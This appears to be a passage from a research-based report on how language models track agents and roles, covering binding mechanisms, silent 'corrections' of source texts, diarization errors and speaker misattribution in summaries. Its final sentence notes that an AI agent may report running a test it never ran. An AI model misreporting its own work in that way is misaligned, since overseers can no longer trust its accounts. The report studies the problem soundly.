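$$h \approx f_{\text{linguist}} \otimes r_{\text{subject}} + f_{\text{see}} \otimes r_{\text{verb}} + f_{\text{chef}} \otimes r_{\text{object}}$$

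The symbol $\otimes$ means multiplying every number in one list by every number in the other. This sum changes when the two people trade places, as in "the chef will see the linguist", whereas adding up the three words would give the same total. After a further linear transformation, the sum accounted for more than 60% of the variation in the numbers at the full stop. Simple classifiers could also read the subject, verb and object from those numbers with high accuracy.

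This is consistent with Denning and colleagues' finding that roles had little influence on the overall representation. They did not find that the models lost track of the words. Their harder question remains open because every sentence Zhang and McCoy used was active and followed one template, so the subject was always the actor. A classifier that had only learned which noun came first would do just as well.

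### What models answer when asked

The simplest behavioural test is to give a model a sentence and ask who did the action. *ROLECUE* (Abtahi and Maksud, 2026) ran this test on eight openly available models that handle both text and images. The sentences describe one person doing something to another, such as pushing or photographing them, and identify the two by shirt colour. The scores below are for text alone, in sentences that mention the affected person first. The English ones are passives like "Blue is pushed by red". German and Japanese can also put the affected person first without a passive, because German articles and Japanese particles mark the roles.

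| Model | English | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM-V-4.5 | 11% | 16% | 42% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 17% | 88% | 100% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 36% | 59% | 100% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 77% | 45% | 95% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 88% | 88% | 71% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 100% | 36% | 100% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Guessing would score 50%, so a score of 17% means Qwen3-VL-8B usually picked the wrong person. It would make that mistake if it took the first person mentioned to be the actor. MiniCPM's score is harder to interpret, because Abtahi and Maksud asked each question twice, with the answer options reversed the second time, and counted MiniCPM as wrong whenever its two answers disagreed.

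These tests are small, with 22 or 24 different sentences per language, and the results depend on how the question is asked. Qwen3-VL-8B did much better on English passives when asked whether the sentence matched a picture. Still, the three largest models made no mistakes in English, and two of them made none in any of the six languages. Three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 also generally scored high on the full set of tasks, though their scores varied by language.

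Models still make mistakes on harder sentences. *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant, 2025) tested 31 models with comprehension questions. One type of sentence nests three acts, as in "The man that the teacher that the student liked called sat." When asked whom the student liked, GPT-5 was right 98% of the time, even with its reasoning effort set to low.

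GPT-5 did worse on sentences like "The chef hired last month worked overtime", which at first seems to be about a chef who hired someone. The question was "Did the chef hire someone?", and answering yes mistakes the person hired for the person who did the hiring. At low effort, GPT-5 scored 65% on these sentences, below the older o3 (95%) and GPT-4.1 (76%). Setting the effort to high raised its score by 29 points. Writers can avoid the ambiguity with "The chef who was hired last month".

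On this evidence, a strong model from 2025 or 2026 will rarely confuse who acted with who was affected when asked about a single clear English sentence. When such a model swaps roles in a summary, the cause is more likely to be an awkward sentence, a long text that requires connecting many sentences, or an unexpected event.

### The pull of expectation

Models sometimes retell an event as it usually happens rather than as it is written. For example, "The mother gave the candle the daughter" literally means that the candle receives the daughter. In *Do large language models resemble humans in language use?* (2023), an early version of ChatGPT interpreted sentences like this non-literally 92% of the time, as if the daughter received the candle.

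The writer may well have meant that, since it is easy to leave out the word "to". An assistant should probably fix such a sentence in an email, but making the same kind of fix in an accident file is risky, because these files are often created to record an unusual event.

Later models can read implausible sentences correctly, but some lose accuracy when they have to do a second task at the same time. *A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models* (Emura and Sugawara, 2026) tested seven models on sentences such as "The bartender was blended by the cocktail". In one condition, the model saw the sentence on its own. In another, numbers and plus signs from an addition problem appeared between the words, and the model had to ignore them. In the third, it had to solve the problem as well as answer a question about the sentence.

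Adding the numbers lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on implausible sentences in four of the six constructions tested. The reasoning models o3-mini and o4-mini showed the same pattern but still answered nearly everything correctly. GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3, Llama-3.3 and Gemma-3 generally did worse when numbers were present, whether or not they had to add them.

GPT-4o often failed on passives that, without their small grammatical words, describe a sensible event in the usual word order, such as "bartender blend cocktail". Emura and Sugawara conclude that models under load rely on the main words and world knowledge. A log full of timestamps and codes is cluttered in a similar way to the test sentences, which had sums between the words, and a model often has to extract dates or fill in a form while it summarises. Whether these conditions have the same effect is untested.

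Experiments with invented verbs suggest one reason why small models rely on meaning. In *Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models*, Wilson and Frank (2026) taught the verb "blorked" to people and to models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, using only active sentences, then tested whether they could use it in the passive. In one experiment, white things blorked red things, a pattern that matches no English verb. People still carried the roles over to the passive, but the models' accuracy dropped. The models succeeded only when the nouns suggested a familiar meaning, as when people blorked drinks. Their ability to use the passive therefore seems tied to familiar verbs.

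### When a model corrects its source

A model's expectations can also override what a longer document plainly states. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Factuality*, put false names into 1,000 Wikipedia texts and asked eight models to summarise them, rephrase them and answer questions about them. For example, if a text calls Confucius an American philosopher, a summary that calls him Chinese without noting the change is true but unfaithful to the text.

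The false names came from two methods. One added random noise to the numbers that represent a name and took the closest word in BERT's vocabulary, which might turn "Einstein" into "Bohr". The other prompted a language model for a different name of the same type. An automatic check then counted an output as a correction if it contained the original name and not the replacement.

With the first method, GPT-4.1's summaries restored 5.9% of the replaced names, compared with 7.7% for o4-mini and 1.9% for Llama-3.2-1B. These rates are low mainly because summaries leave out most names. When a summary included either the original name or the false one, GPT-4.1 gave only the original about a third of the time, o4-mini about two fifths, and Llama about one time in seventeen. The second method produced fewer corrections (12% for GPT-4.1 by the same measure), perhaps because its replacements fitted the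 text better and looked less like errors.

Larger models generally restored more of the replaced names, probably because they know more about the people and places in the texts. Models also restored names near the beginning of a text more often. GPT-4o restored 11.8% of the names replaced in the first quarter but only 1.0% of those in the last. Much of this gap exists because summaries mention early names more often, but even among the names that summaries mentioned, the rate was about twice as high at the beginning.

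To see how corrections come about, Li and colleagues looked at outputs that contained both the original name and its replacement. They describe three mechanisms:

- In error correction, the model contradicts the source openly. A text that called Kilimanjaro the world's highest mountain became "Mount Everest, not Kilimanjaro".
- In coreference and homonym mixing, the model loses track of which names refer to the same thing. For example, it treats IBM and International Business Machines as two companies.
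- In conflation and fabrication, the model joins separate people or events. One source said that a film starred Leonardo DiCaprio and that Brad Pitt won an award that year. The retelling put both men in an "award-winning film".

The first two examples are mainly errors about names, but the last is a role error because it gives Pitt a part in someone else's film and moves his award to that film. Li and colleagues didn't observe these mechanisms in the silent corrections, where only the original name appears, so it is an inference that the same mechanisms produce those corrections.

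Adding an instruction to "Only use the context and knowledge in the given text", and not the model's own knowledge, roughly halved the corrections GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o made in summaries. For GPT-4.1, the rate fell from over 5% to under 2.5% with the first method. The instruction is easy to add and worth including whenever matching the source matters more than being factually correct.

Li and colleagues replaced names but kept the roles the same, so their rates don't show how often a model would change "the patient injected the nurse" to the more usual "the nurse injected the patient." The bartender sentences show that models can make that kind of mistake, but they come from an artificial test with no surrounding document. Prior knowledge can override a stated cause in the same way.

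### Human readers make similar mistakes

People misread implausible sentences too. The psychologist Fernanda Ferreira showed in 2003 that readers often misinterpret sentences with an unusual word order, such as passives, especially when the literal meaning is unlikely. *What Makes Language Models Good-enough?* (Asami and Sugawara, 2024) summarises the "good-enough" theory that grew out of such findings, which holds that people often build only as much of a sentence's meaning as they need for their purpose. This saves effort, and it usually works because most sentences describe plausible events.

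Even careful readers seem slow to use roles. Lee, Nair and Feldman (2024), in *A Psycholinguistic Evaluation of Language Models' Sensitivity to Argument Roles*, discuss experiments that recorded brain activity while people read phrases like "which customer the waitress served" and "which waitress the customer served". The early response to "served" was similar in both phrases, although the second reverses the usual roles. The small models they tested, versions of GPT-2, BERT and RoBERTa, also distinguished the two phrases only weakly. People do use the roles when they have time to think. *What BERT is not* (2019) reports that when people complete such phrases themselves, a verb that suits one order is on average 23 percentage points less common after the other order.

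Emura and Sugawara gave their bartender sentences to people as well, though only 14 participants passed the checks. When the participants also had to do sums, their accuracy fell from 92% to 75% on implausible sentences and from 95% to 82% on plausible ones.

People did worse than the best models on difficult grammar. Participants in Amouyal and colleagues' study correctly answered 32% of the questions about nested sentences and 42% of those about sentences like the one with the hired chef. They saw each sentence one word at a time, couldn't go back, and had five seconds to answer, so someone who can reread the text should do better. But someone checking a summary in a hurry may miss the same role swap that the model made, particularly if the swap turns a strange event into a normal one.

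## How a model keeps track of people over a long text

An accident file may name a dozen people and report several acts by each of them. A model can understand every sentence of it and still go wrong, because it has to find the right person again when it mentions an act from ten pages earlier. The simplest version of the problem has two people and two objects:

> Ann holds the key, Ben holds the map.

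Nothing about the words "Ben" and "map" connects them in general. The connection exists only in this text, so a model that has to say who holds the map must create a binding while reading and use it later. Researchers have a fairly detailed account of how this works:

1. While reading the first clause, the model adds matching marks to its numbers for "Ann" and for "key".
2. It adds a different pair of matching marks to its numbers for "Ben" and for "map".
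3. When a question mentions the map, the model retrieves the name whose mark matches the map's.

A mark works like the number on a cloakroom ticket, which is unrelated to the coat or its owner and only has to match the number attached to the coat.

### Exchanging the marks

This account goes back to Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, who called the marks *binding IDs*. They proposed that a model's numbers for a word are the sum of two parts, one for the word itself and one for the pair it belongs to. For a person $e$ and an attribute $a$ in pair number $k$:

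$$\Gamma_E(e,k) = f_E(e) + b_E(k), \qquad \Gamma_A(a,k) = f_A(a) + b_A(k)$$

To test this, Feng and Steinhardt told LLaMA-30B, a model from 2023, that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, and asked which city each lives in. If the formula is right, averaging over many such texts cancels out the particular words and leaves the difference between the two marks. They estimated that difference from 500 samples, then added it to the numbers for one country and subtracted it from the numbers for the other. This exchanged the marks without changing the text.

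| What they exchanged | Correct about the first person | Correct about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 99% | 100% |
| The countries' marks | 0% | 3% |
| The people's marks | 0% | 1% |
| Both | 97% | 99% |

Exchanging one set of marks made the model put Alice in Bangkok and Bob in Paris. Exchanging both sets made the marks match again and restored the right answers. Changes of the same size in random directions had almost no effect, so the swapped answers didn't come from general damage to the model.

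In another experiment, they gradually moved one pair's marks towards the other's in LLaMA-13B. As the marks came close together, accuracy fell to about 50%, the same as guessing. A model can therefore confuse two people whose marks are too similar, even while keeping track of both names.

Training seems to produce such marks when the text is varied enough. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small models from scratch on sequences like "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", where the right continuation is "tall". When any word could appear as either a name or an attribute, exchanging the marks changed the answer every time. When each word appeared only as a name or only as an attribute, exchanging the marks changed the answer 44% of the time, which suggests that these models relied partly on the words themselves.

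### Three routes back to a name

Two pairs are easy to keep apart. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) tested nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters on lists of up to 20 groups, such as "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, and Tim loves tea." They found that the models combine three ways of answering a question like "What does Tim love?"

- By position, the model works out that the question concerns the fourth group and retrieves the drink or food from there.
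- By word, it retrieves whatever belongs with "Tim".
- By direct pointer, it uses a reference that leads straight to "tea", which an earlier step has already picked out.

On ordinary text, all three lead to the same answer. To tell them apart, Gur-Arieh and colleagues ran the model on a second text, with the pairs rearranged so that Ann comes second and loves pie, and asked what Ann loves. They copied the model's numbers at the last token of that question into its run on the original text, just before the model retrieved the answer in that run.

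| Route | What the copied numbers refer to | Answer in the original text |
|---|---|---|
| Position | The second group | Jam |
| Word | Ann | Ale |
| Direct pointer | Pie | Pie |

In lists of 20, position almost entirely determined the answer at the beginning and end. In the middle, it determined only about 20% of the answers, and many of the others came from groups near the right position. The 20% was measured in a model with conflicting numbers copied into it, so it isn't an error rate. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues made position agree with one of the other routes, the model consistently gave the answer those two routes shared.

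Which of the other routes helps most depends on word order. Tim comes before tea in the text, so the numbers for "tea" can include information about Tim, but the numbers for "Tim" can't include anything about tea. The word route therefore works well for "What does Tim love?", but the model relies more on the direct pointer for "Who loves tea?" A model summarizing an accident often has to answer the second kind of question, because in an active sentence the actor comes before the act.

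Gur-Arieh and colleagues also wrote the combination as a formula. Each group $i$ gets a score:

$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}(i \mid i_P, \sigma^2) + w_{\text{lex}}\,\mathbf{1}[i = i_L] + w_{\text{ref}}\,\mathbf{1}[i = i_R]$$

The position route adds a bell curve centred on group $i_P$, so neighbouring groups also get a share of the score. The curve is wider in the middle of the list. The word route adds a single spike at $i_L$, and the direct pointer adds one at $i_R$. For Gemma-2-2B, the formula's predictions matched the model's actual probabilities with a similarity of 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1. A version that used only position, as an exact index, reached 0.44, slightly worse than assuming that every group was equally likely.

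### How a slip becomes a misattribution

Suppose the hospital story is part of a file in which 20 members of staff each do something, with Brandt and Lim next to each other in the middle. The summary so far reads "The prescription was misread by", and the model needs a name. Position leads to the right part of the file but gives Lim nearly as high a score as Brandt, so the direct pointer has to decide between them. The scores below are invented and leave out the other 18 people. They turn into probabilities in the usual way:

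$$p(\text{Brandt}) = \frac{e^{s_B}}{e^{s_B} + e^{s_L}}$$

| | Brandt's score | Lim's score | Probability of "Brandt" | Probability of "Lim" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong pointer | 2.0 + 3.0 = 5.0 | 1.7 | 96% | 4% |
| Weak pointer | 2.0 + 0.2 = 2.2 | 1.7 | 62% | 38% |

With the weak pointer, software that picks names in proportion to their probabilities would choose Lim more than a third of the time. The sentence might then continue "who injected the full syringe", which is true of Lim. The finished sentence would be fluent, but its first half would be a misattribution.

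This kind of slip happens at retrieval, while the right binding is still in the model. *Legible Failures* (Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari, 2026) looked for such slips in 16 openly available models with up to 14 billion parameters. Each model read eight pairs of words, then 64 random tokens, and had to name one word's partner. When it named the wrong one, the researchers used a simple classifier to predict the right partner from the numbers the model had computed. In the median model, the classifier identified the right partner for 29% of these errors, compared with 12.5% by chance. In an easier version, with four pairs and no random tokens, it did so for 47% to 80% of errors, compared with 25% by chance.

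So some wrong answers are retrieval slips, but on the harder task most weren't recoverable this way. Either the model had no usable binding, or it stored the binding in a form the classifier couldn't read. Ravulapalli and colleagues also pushed the models' numbers towards the partner the classifier had found. This raised accuracy in all eight models they tried, by an average of 17 percentage points, but it also made some correct answers wrong.

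### Several facts about each person

People in real files do more than one thing. In *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026) used texts that give, for example, the birthplace and current home of several people. In Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B, the numbers for the cities form a rough grid. One direction corresponds to the person and the other to the type of fact, each in order of first mention. When Dai and colleagues moved the model's numbers one step along either direction, the score of the original answer fell and the score of the answer in the neighbouring cell rose.

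The grid suggests that a summary could slip in either of two directions. It could keep Brandt but pick another of Brandt's acts, in which case the statement might still be true, or it could keep the type of act but pick another person, which is a misattribution.

Facts also change in the course of a text. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found no sign that models keep an up-to-date picture of who has what. The test texts describe seven boxes, then objects being put in, taken out or moved, and end with a question about one box. Classifiers using CodeLlama-13B's internal numbers at that point could tell whether an object was in that box with nearly 90% accuracy (chance was about 50%). Classifiers predicting where each mentioned object was scored below 30% (chance was about 12%). The model apparently gathers the relevant facts only when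 a question requires them.

Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, reached a similar conclusion about swaps. Suppose Box R contains a rabbit, Box S contains a sock, and the text then swaps them. The four Gemma and Llama models they tested kept the original pairs and applied the swap when asked about Box R, retrieving "sock" from its first mention. If models write summaries the same way, they have to find and apply a change again each time it matters.

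### What each person knew

Investigators often need to know who was aware of a danger, as well as who acted. In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) studied how models track what people believe, using short stories in which two people each fill a container with a drink. The model has to say what one of them believes a container holds, and the right answer is "unknown" if that person couldn't see it being filled.

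In Llama-3-70B, a model from 2024, the marks recorded whether each person, container and drink came first or second. To answer, the model used the marks of the person and the container to find the mark of the right drink, and then used that mark to retrieve the word.

Prakash and colleagues separated the steps by copying numbers from a second story that reversed the order of the people and containers and used different drinks. In one example, the original answer was "coffee" and the second story's answer was "tea". Copying the numbers from a late layer produced "tea", because the model had already retrieved the word. Copying them from a middle layer produced "beer", which was wrong in both stories. At that stage the numbers referred only to the first drink mentioned, which was beer in the original story.

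When a story said that one person could watch the other, the model created another mark that linked the two and used it to retrieve what the watcher had seen. The experiments used only stories the model already answered correctly, so they explain how it succeeds but don't measure how often it fails. In the hospital story, Dr Hale's knowledge about the syringe depends on a similar link, Lim's warning. A summary that leaves out the warning makes a decision to override a colleague look like an oversight.

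### What makes binding harder

Examining a model's internal workings requires access to its weights, so these experiments use openly available models, mostly from 2023 to 2025, rather than the strongest chatbots of 2026. They also test models on short-answer questions, not summaries. The results still suggest which kinds of text are likely to cause errors, though the evidence is stronger for some kinds than for others.

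The best-supported factor is the number of participants. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues increased their lists from 3 groups to 20, position became less reliable for groups in the middle. Longer lists also make longer texts, so they padded the short lists with filler sentences to the same length, and the number of groups still mattered more than length. Length also had some effect. With 10,000 tokens of filler, Gemma-2-2B lost nearly all information about position for the first half of the list, except for the first group.

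A model can use a less reliable route without giving more wrong answers, though. Drożdż and Heilbron (2026), in *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, asked people and models where objects ended up in short stories. People's accuracy on open questions fell from 87% with one object in one place to 65% with three objects moving among three places. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, both from 2024, stayed close to 100% even with four objects and four places. People had 40 seconds to read each story, so they would probably have done better with more time. The stories were also far shorter than an accident file, and the questions were about where things were, not who had moved them.

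The closest evidence on similar names comes from a test with objects. Tang and colleagues wrote texts in which two boxes each contain a pill and somebody removes the pill from one of them. When asked about the other box, CodeLlama-13B left out its pill in 56% of cases and Llama-3.1-70B in 27%. The models had attached the removal to the word "pill" rather than to the pill in a particular box. When Tang and colleagues erased that signal, the models included the missing pill in about three quarters of the cases they had previously got wrong. If people's names work the same way, a model summarizing a file in which one nurse called Lim goes off duty could leave out a second nurse called Lim. Models might also mark names that merely look alike, such as Brandt and Brand, in ways that are hard to tell apart, but that is a guess.

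Pronouns are also a plausible cause of these errors. In "Lim phoned Brandt. She had already sent the syringe", the model has to work out whom "she" refers to before it can connect the syringe with anyone. If "she" is Brandt but the model picks Lim, it stores the wrong binding and will repeat the mistake even if it retrieves that binding perfectly. The binding experiments mostly refer to participants by name, so they don't measure this. A transcript without speaker labels creates a similar problem because the speaker's name is missing.

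A change of title could plausibly cause errors too. Suppose a file introduces Lim as a nurse, reports on page 40 that Lim has become ward manager, and says on page 45 that "the ward manager" signed a form. To name the person who signed, the model has to use the promotion reported on page 40. Oh and Demberg's results suggest that a model makes this kind of update at the moment of retrieval, but their case, in which one explicit sentence swaps the contents of two boxes, is much easier.

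### Summaries made from summaries

Software often summarises a very long source in parts and then combines the partial summaries. The marks the model uses to tell people apart exist only while it processes a particular text. The run that combines the summaries receives only their words, so any connection they leave out is lost.

| | Source | Partial summaries | Combined summary |
|---|---|---|---|
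| One person becomes two | Part 1: Brandt, the pharmacist, misreads the prescription. Part 2: Brandt phones the ward. | "The pharmacist misread the prescription." "Brandt phoned the ward." | "After the pharmacist misread the prescription, a colleague, Brandt, phoned the ward." |
| Two people become one | Part 1: Lim, a nurse, gives the injection. Part 2: Moss, another nurse, calls for help. | "A nurse gave the injection." "The nurse called for help." | "The nurse who gave the injection then called for help." |

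Every partial summary in the table is faithful to its own part of the source, so checking each one against that part wouldn't catch the errors. They appear only in the last step, where the model has to decide whether two descriptions refer to the same person but no longer has the evidence.

Llama 2 made both kinds of error in the short-story study, where it summarised the longer stories in parts. That fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the study didn't compare the same model's summaries of whole and divided versions of the same stories. Splitting a source isn't the only cause, as the IBM example from *Harmful Factuality* shows.

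## Who said what: summaries of conversations and transcripts

A written account usually names the person who acts. In conversation people say "I" and "you" instead, and a transcript connects those words to a person only through the label on each turn. Suppose the hospital records a meeting about Mr Osei's overdose, and Lim tells Dr Hale, "I warned you about the syringe." With the right label, a summary can report that Lim warned Dr Hale. If the software transcribes every word correctly but puts Dr Hale's name on that turn, the same words seem to mean that Dr Hale warned Lim.

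Errors about who said what can arise at two stages. Software first transcribes the audio and labels the speakers, and a language model then rewrites their first-person speech as a third-person report.

### From sound to labelled text

Speech recognition produces the words, and a separate process called diarization works out who spoke when. He, Guan and colleagues (2025, revised 2026), in *Interactive In-Meeting Speaker Correction with Human Feedback*, describe a typical arrangement for live meetings, in which each participant records a few seconds of speech at the start:

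1. The speech recogniser cuts the audio into segments and writes down the words in each one, with their times.
2. Another model turns the sound of each segment into a list of numbers that represents the voice.
3. The software compares that list with those from the participants' samples and labels the segment with the closest match.

Many errors start in the first step, when the recogniser splits the audio based on where it detects speech, which isn't always where the speaker changes. When people reply quickly, a segment can contain several voices, but the software still gives it a single speaker label.

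This happened in a meeting from AMI, a collection of recordings researchers have used since 2005. Three people, here called A, B and C, spoke four times in quick succession, and Google's speech recogniser put all four utterances into one segment. He and colleagues then added a step that checks the voice in short overlapping windows and splits a segment where the speaker seems to change. The last column shows the labels after a simulated participant pointed out the first error.

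| Words | Actual speaker | Original label | After splitting | After the correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I can explain it" | A | B | C | A |
| "Yeah" | B | B | C | C |
| "Have you annotated your code nicely?" | C | B | C | C |
| "Oh yeah", then an admission that the code is full of rubbish | A | B | B | B |

In the original transcript, B asks a question and answers it. The split separates the two but attributes the answer to the wrong person, and the correction doesn't fix that. A summary of the final version would probably still say B's code was a mess, when the code was A's.

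Overlapping speech is harder still, because no single speaker label is correct when two people talk at once. He and colleagues excluded it from their scoring for this reason, so their error rates probably understate the problem in meetings where people often talk over each other.

The usual measure of these mistakes is the diarization error rate, which adds up three kinds of error by duration:

$$\text{DER} = \frac{\text{missed speech} + \text{false alarms} + \text{speaker confusion}}{\text{total speech}}$$

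Speaker confusion is the only part of the error rate that counts one person's words being given to another. *From Who Said What to Who They Are* (2025) reports results for two widely used open-source programs on real conversations between clinicians and patients. Sortformer's error rate was 21.1%, including 7.9 percentage points of speaker confusion, and Pyannote's was 22.7%, including 9.2 points. The programs attributed roughly one second of speech in twelve to the wrong person. Because the error rate measures time, a wrong label on a patient's "no" hardly affects it, even though that word may settle whether the patient has an allergy.

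Software that doesn't know in advance how many people are present can also miscount them. Cornell, Boeddeker and colleagues reviewed systems from CHiME-7 and CHiME-8, two competitions in transcribing conversations from distant microphones, in *Recent Trends in Distant Conversational Speech Recognition* (2025). They found counting errors particularly damaging because the later steps depend on the count. If the software finds three speakers in a meeting of four, two people may share a label throughout.

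Using one model both to transcribe speech and to identify the speakers can help. In *DiaWhisper-DPO*, Li, Barata and colleagues (2026) adapted the speech recogniser Whisper to write the words and mark them as the clinician's or the patient's at the same time. On 29 interviews from depression-screening research, the model got the role right 97.3% of the time, and its diarization error rate was 72% lower than that of the best system built from separate programs. After retraining on a second collection of interviews, however, it got the role right only 75.7% of the time, so a product's accuracy on one set of recordings is evidently a poor guide to its accuracy on another.

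### Transcripts without names

Some transcripts have no speaker labels. Caulfield, in *Caption Files and Attribution Reversal in LLMs*, describes an error that may have resulted from this. In the film *Mogambo*, Clark Gable warns that a chimpanzee would "bite your finger off just for fun". Google's AI Overview, which answers search queries with a language model, got the line right but attributed it to Ava Gardner and changed the chimpanzee to a panther.

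Caulfield, who runs a fact-checking tool for films, looked at the search results the tool had retrieved for a nearby line. They included a site that hosts caption files, which list every line of dialogue and its time but not the speaker. According to Caulfield, the model has the exact words from such a file but has to guess who says them from what people have written online about the surrounding scenes.

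That would explain how a model can quote a line perfectly but name the wrong speaker. But this is one author's diagnosis of one film. Caulfield inspected the searches a different tool ran for a different line, and didn't test whether the mistake disappears when the caption file is removed. The proposed remedy, also untested but easy to try, is to have the model write out the scene with a speaker for every line, check those speakers against other sources, and only then describe what happens. The same precaution would make sense for any unlabelled recording, including police body-camera audio.

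### Whether a summary repairs wrong labels

A model can sometimes detect from the content that a speaker label must be wrong, such as when the same person seems to ask and answer a question. Cornell and colleagues' review includes an experiment that might have shown how often models do this. They gave Gemini 2.0 Flash the competitors' transcripts of short office meetings with four to eight participants and asked for summaries of about 200 words that kept track of who said what. GPT-4o scored the summaries against the correct transcripts.

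Transcript quality made little difference to the summaries' scores. Some systems got both the word and the speaker right only about half the time, yet their summaries scored roughly as well as those from systems that did so about 80% of the time. Across all the meetings, transcript errors correlated moderately (−0.54) with the score for factual consistency and more weakly with the scores for relevance and coherence.

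Cornell and colleagues see this as evidence that language models are good at recovering from bad transcripts. That seems right for missing and garbled words, but one of their control tests casts doubt on whether models also recover from wrong speaker labels. They made three altered versions of the correct transcripts: one with a random speaker label on each utterance, one with half the words deleted, and one with both changes. The scores they report dropped clearly only for the two versions with deleted words.

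Gemini is very unlikely to have repaired the random labels, because the participants appeared only as "speaker 1", "speaker 2" and so on, and little in the text showed which number belonged to whom. More likely, GPT-4o's scores don't reflect most wrong attributions. If so, the experiment can't measure how often summaries repair wrong labels or pass them on.

Without the instruction to attribute statements, the summaries were so generic that their scores had no noticeable correlation with transcript errors. A summary such as "the team discussed the budget" can't credit the wrong person with a proposal because it doesn't identify who made the proposal.

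### Letting participants correct the labels

People in a meeting usually know who has just spoken, so He and colleagues designed a way for them to correct the transcript as it grows. Participants see a short summary of the last ten utterances, about 38 words instead of 153, because reading the whole transcript would be too distracting. If the summary names the wrong speaker, somebody can say, "Hey Cobi, it wasn't Sara who mentioned overfitting; it was Rosa." A language model then finds the misattributed words in the transcript and changes their speaker label. If the passage is long enough, the software also saves it as a new sample of Rosa's voice.

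They tested the method on 16 AMI meetings, with GPT-4o in the role of the participants.

| Version | Speech credited to the wrong person |
|---|---|
| Original system | 22.1% |
| Splitting merged segments | 17.3% |
| Splitting and relabelling | 17.7% |
| Splitting and new voice samples | 12.6% |
| Splitting, relabelling and new voice samples | 10.4% |

The full method cut speaker errors by 53% and the overall diarization error rate by 32%. Relabelling alone gave no improvement over splitting. Most of the further improvement came from the new voice samples, which help the software recognise the same person later, so corrections help most early in a meeting.

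Real participants may do better or worse than these figures suggest. GPT-4o wrote its corrections by comparing the summary with the correct transcript, which nobody in a meeting has. It also made mistakes. When He and colleagues checked its corrections on eight other meetings, 79% were accurate. Three of the researchers tried a simpler prototype for about 51 minutes. They made 13 corrections, which typically took 18 or 19 seconds each, and the prototype detected nine of them.

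Participants see only the summary, so they can't correct a transcript error that the summary leaves out. The summary can also be wrong where the transcript is right, and a correction based on it then introduces an error into the transcript.

### From "I" and "you" to the third person

Even with perfect speaker labels, the model has to replace each "I" and "you" with the right person. *DIAL-SUMMER*, published in February 2026, is a good test of this step because its sources are 192 written conversations in which a person and an AI assistant take turns, and every turn is labeled with its speaker. These conversations need no speech recognition or diarization, so any confusion between the speakers must come from the model that wrote the summaries, Llama-3.3-70B.

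The conversations have 4 to 20 turns, and the summaries have 2 to 9 sentences. Two trained annotators checked each summary for ten types of error, and the researchers settled disagreements between the annotators. Three of the types are most relevant to this report, and the examples of them come from a conversation in which a person asks for a steak and mushroom recipe. The assistant replies that it is looking one up online, then describes a dish with roasted beets and potato salad, and the person says the dish sounds very yummy.

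| Error | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker misattribution | The summary swaps the speakers or refers to the wrong one | The assistant finds that the recipe sounds yummy |
| Wrong linking | The summary uses items from the conversation but connects the wrong ones | The dish comes with "roasted potato and beet salad" |
| Viewpoint distortion | The summary presents what somebody said as a fact | The assistant "began looking up a recipe" |

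Speaker misattribution covers only the people in the conversation. Suppose Lim tells a colleague that Brandt misread the prescription and Dr Hale overrode the warning. A summary could correctly name Lim as the speaker but say that Dr Hale misread the prescription and Brandt overrode the warning. That error would be classed as wrong linking, so anyone who looks only at the misattribution label would miss role errors in the events people talk about.

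About 24% of the summaries had at least one hallucination error about speakers or turns. This category covers speaker misattribution, turns told in the wrong order, and assumptions about a speaker's identity, such as gender, though no identity assumptions occurred. Speaker misattribution affected at most 24% of the summaries, and probably fewer, because the figure also includes turns in the wrong order. Errors in the content of a turn, including wrong linking, were more common and appeared in 62% of summaries.

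Even the upper limit applies to one model from 2024 in a very easy setting. The conversations had only two speakers, and one was an AI assistant, whose part is hard to confuse with the other speaker's. In a meeting of eight colleagues, a model has many more chances to attribute a statement to the wrong person.

Speaker misattribution and wrong linking mostly occurred in the middle of a summary, but the middle is also the largest part. In a five-sentence summary, for example, the researchers counted three sentences as the middle, so errors scattered at random would usually land there too. The position of viewpoint distortion is more informative, because it tended to occur at the beginning, which is a single sentence in a summary of that length.

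### When a claim becomes an event

Viewpoint distortion appeared in 40 of the 192 summaries (20.8%). In the recipe example, the assistant did say that it was looking up a recipe, so the summary has the right speaker and nearly the right words. But the conversation doesn't show whether the assistant searched for anything, and it may have made up the dish. "The assistant said it was looking up a recipe" would be faithful, but "the assistant began looking up a recipe" presents the assistant's claim as fact.

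The errors cluster at the beginning because people often open a conversation by explaining why they need something. If someone writes that their landlord has refused to return a deposit, a summary may start by stating the refusal as fact, leaving out who claimed it. The same thing happened in the earlier example, where "Lim said that Brandt misread the prescription" became "Brandt misread the prescription".

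*DIAL-SUMMER* treats this type of error as partly a matter of judgement and doesn't count it in its hallucination total. Few readers would mind it in a summary of a chat about dinner, but in a summary of a dispute between a customer and a bank, it can lead to a decision in favour of whoever spoke first. It is just as serious when an AI agent reports on its own work, because an agent saying it ran a test isn't evidence that it did.

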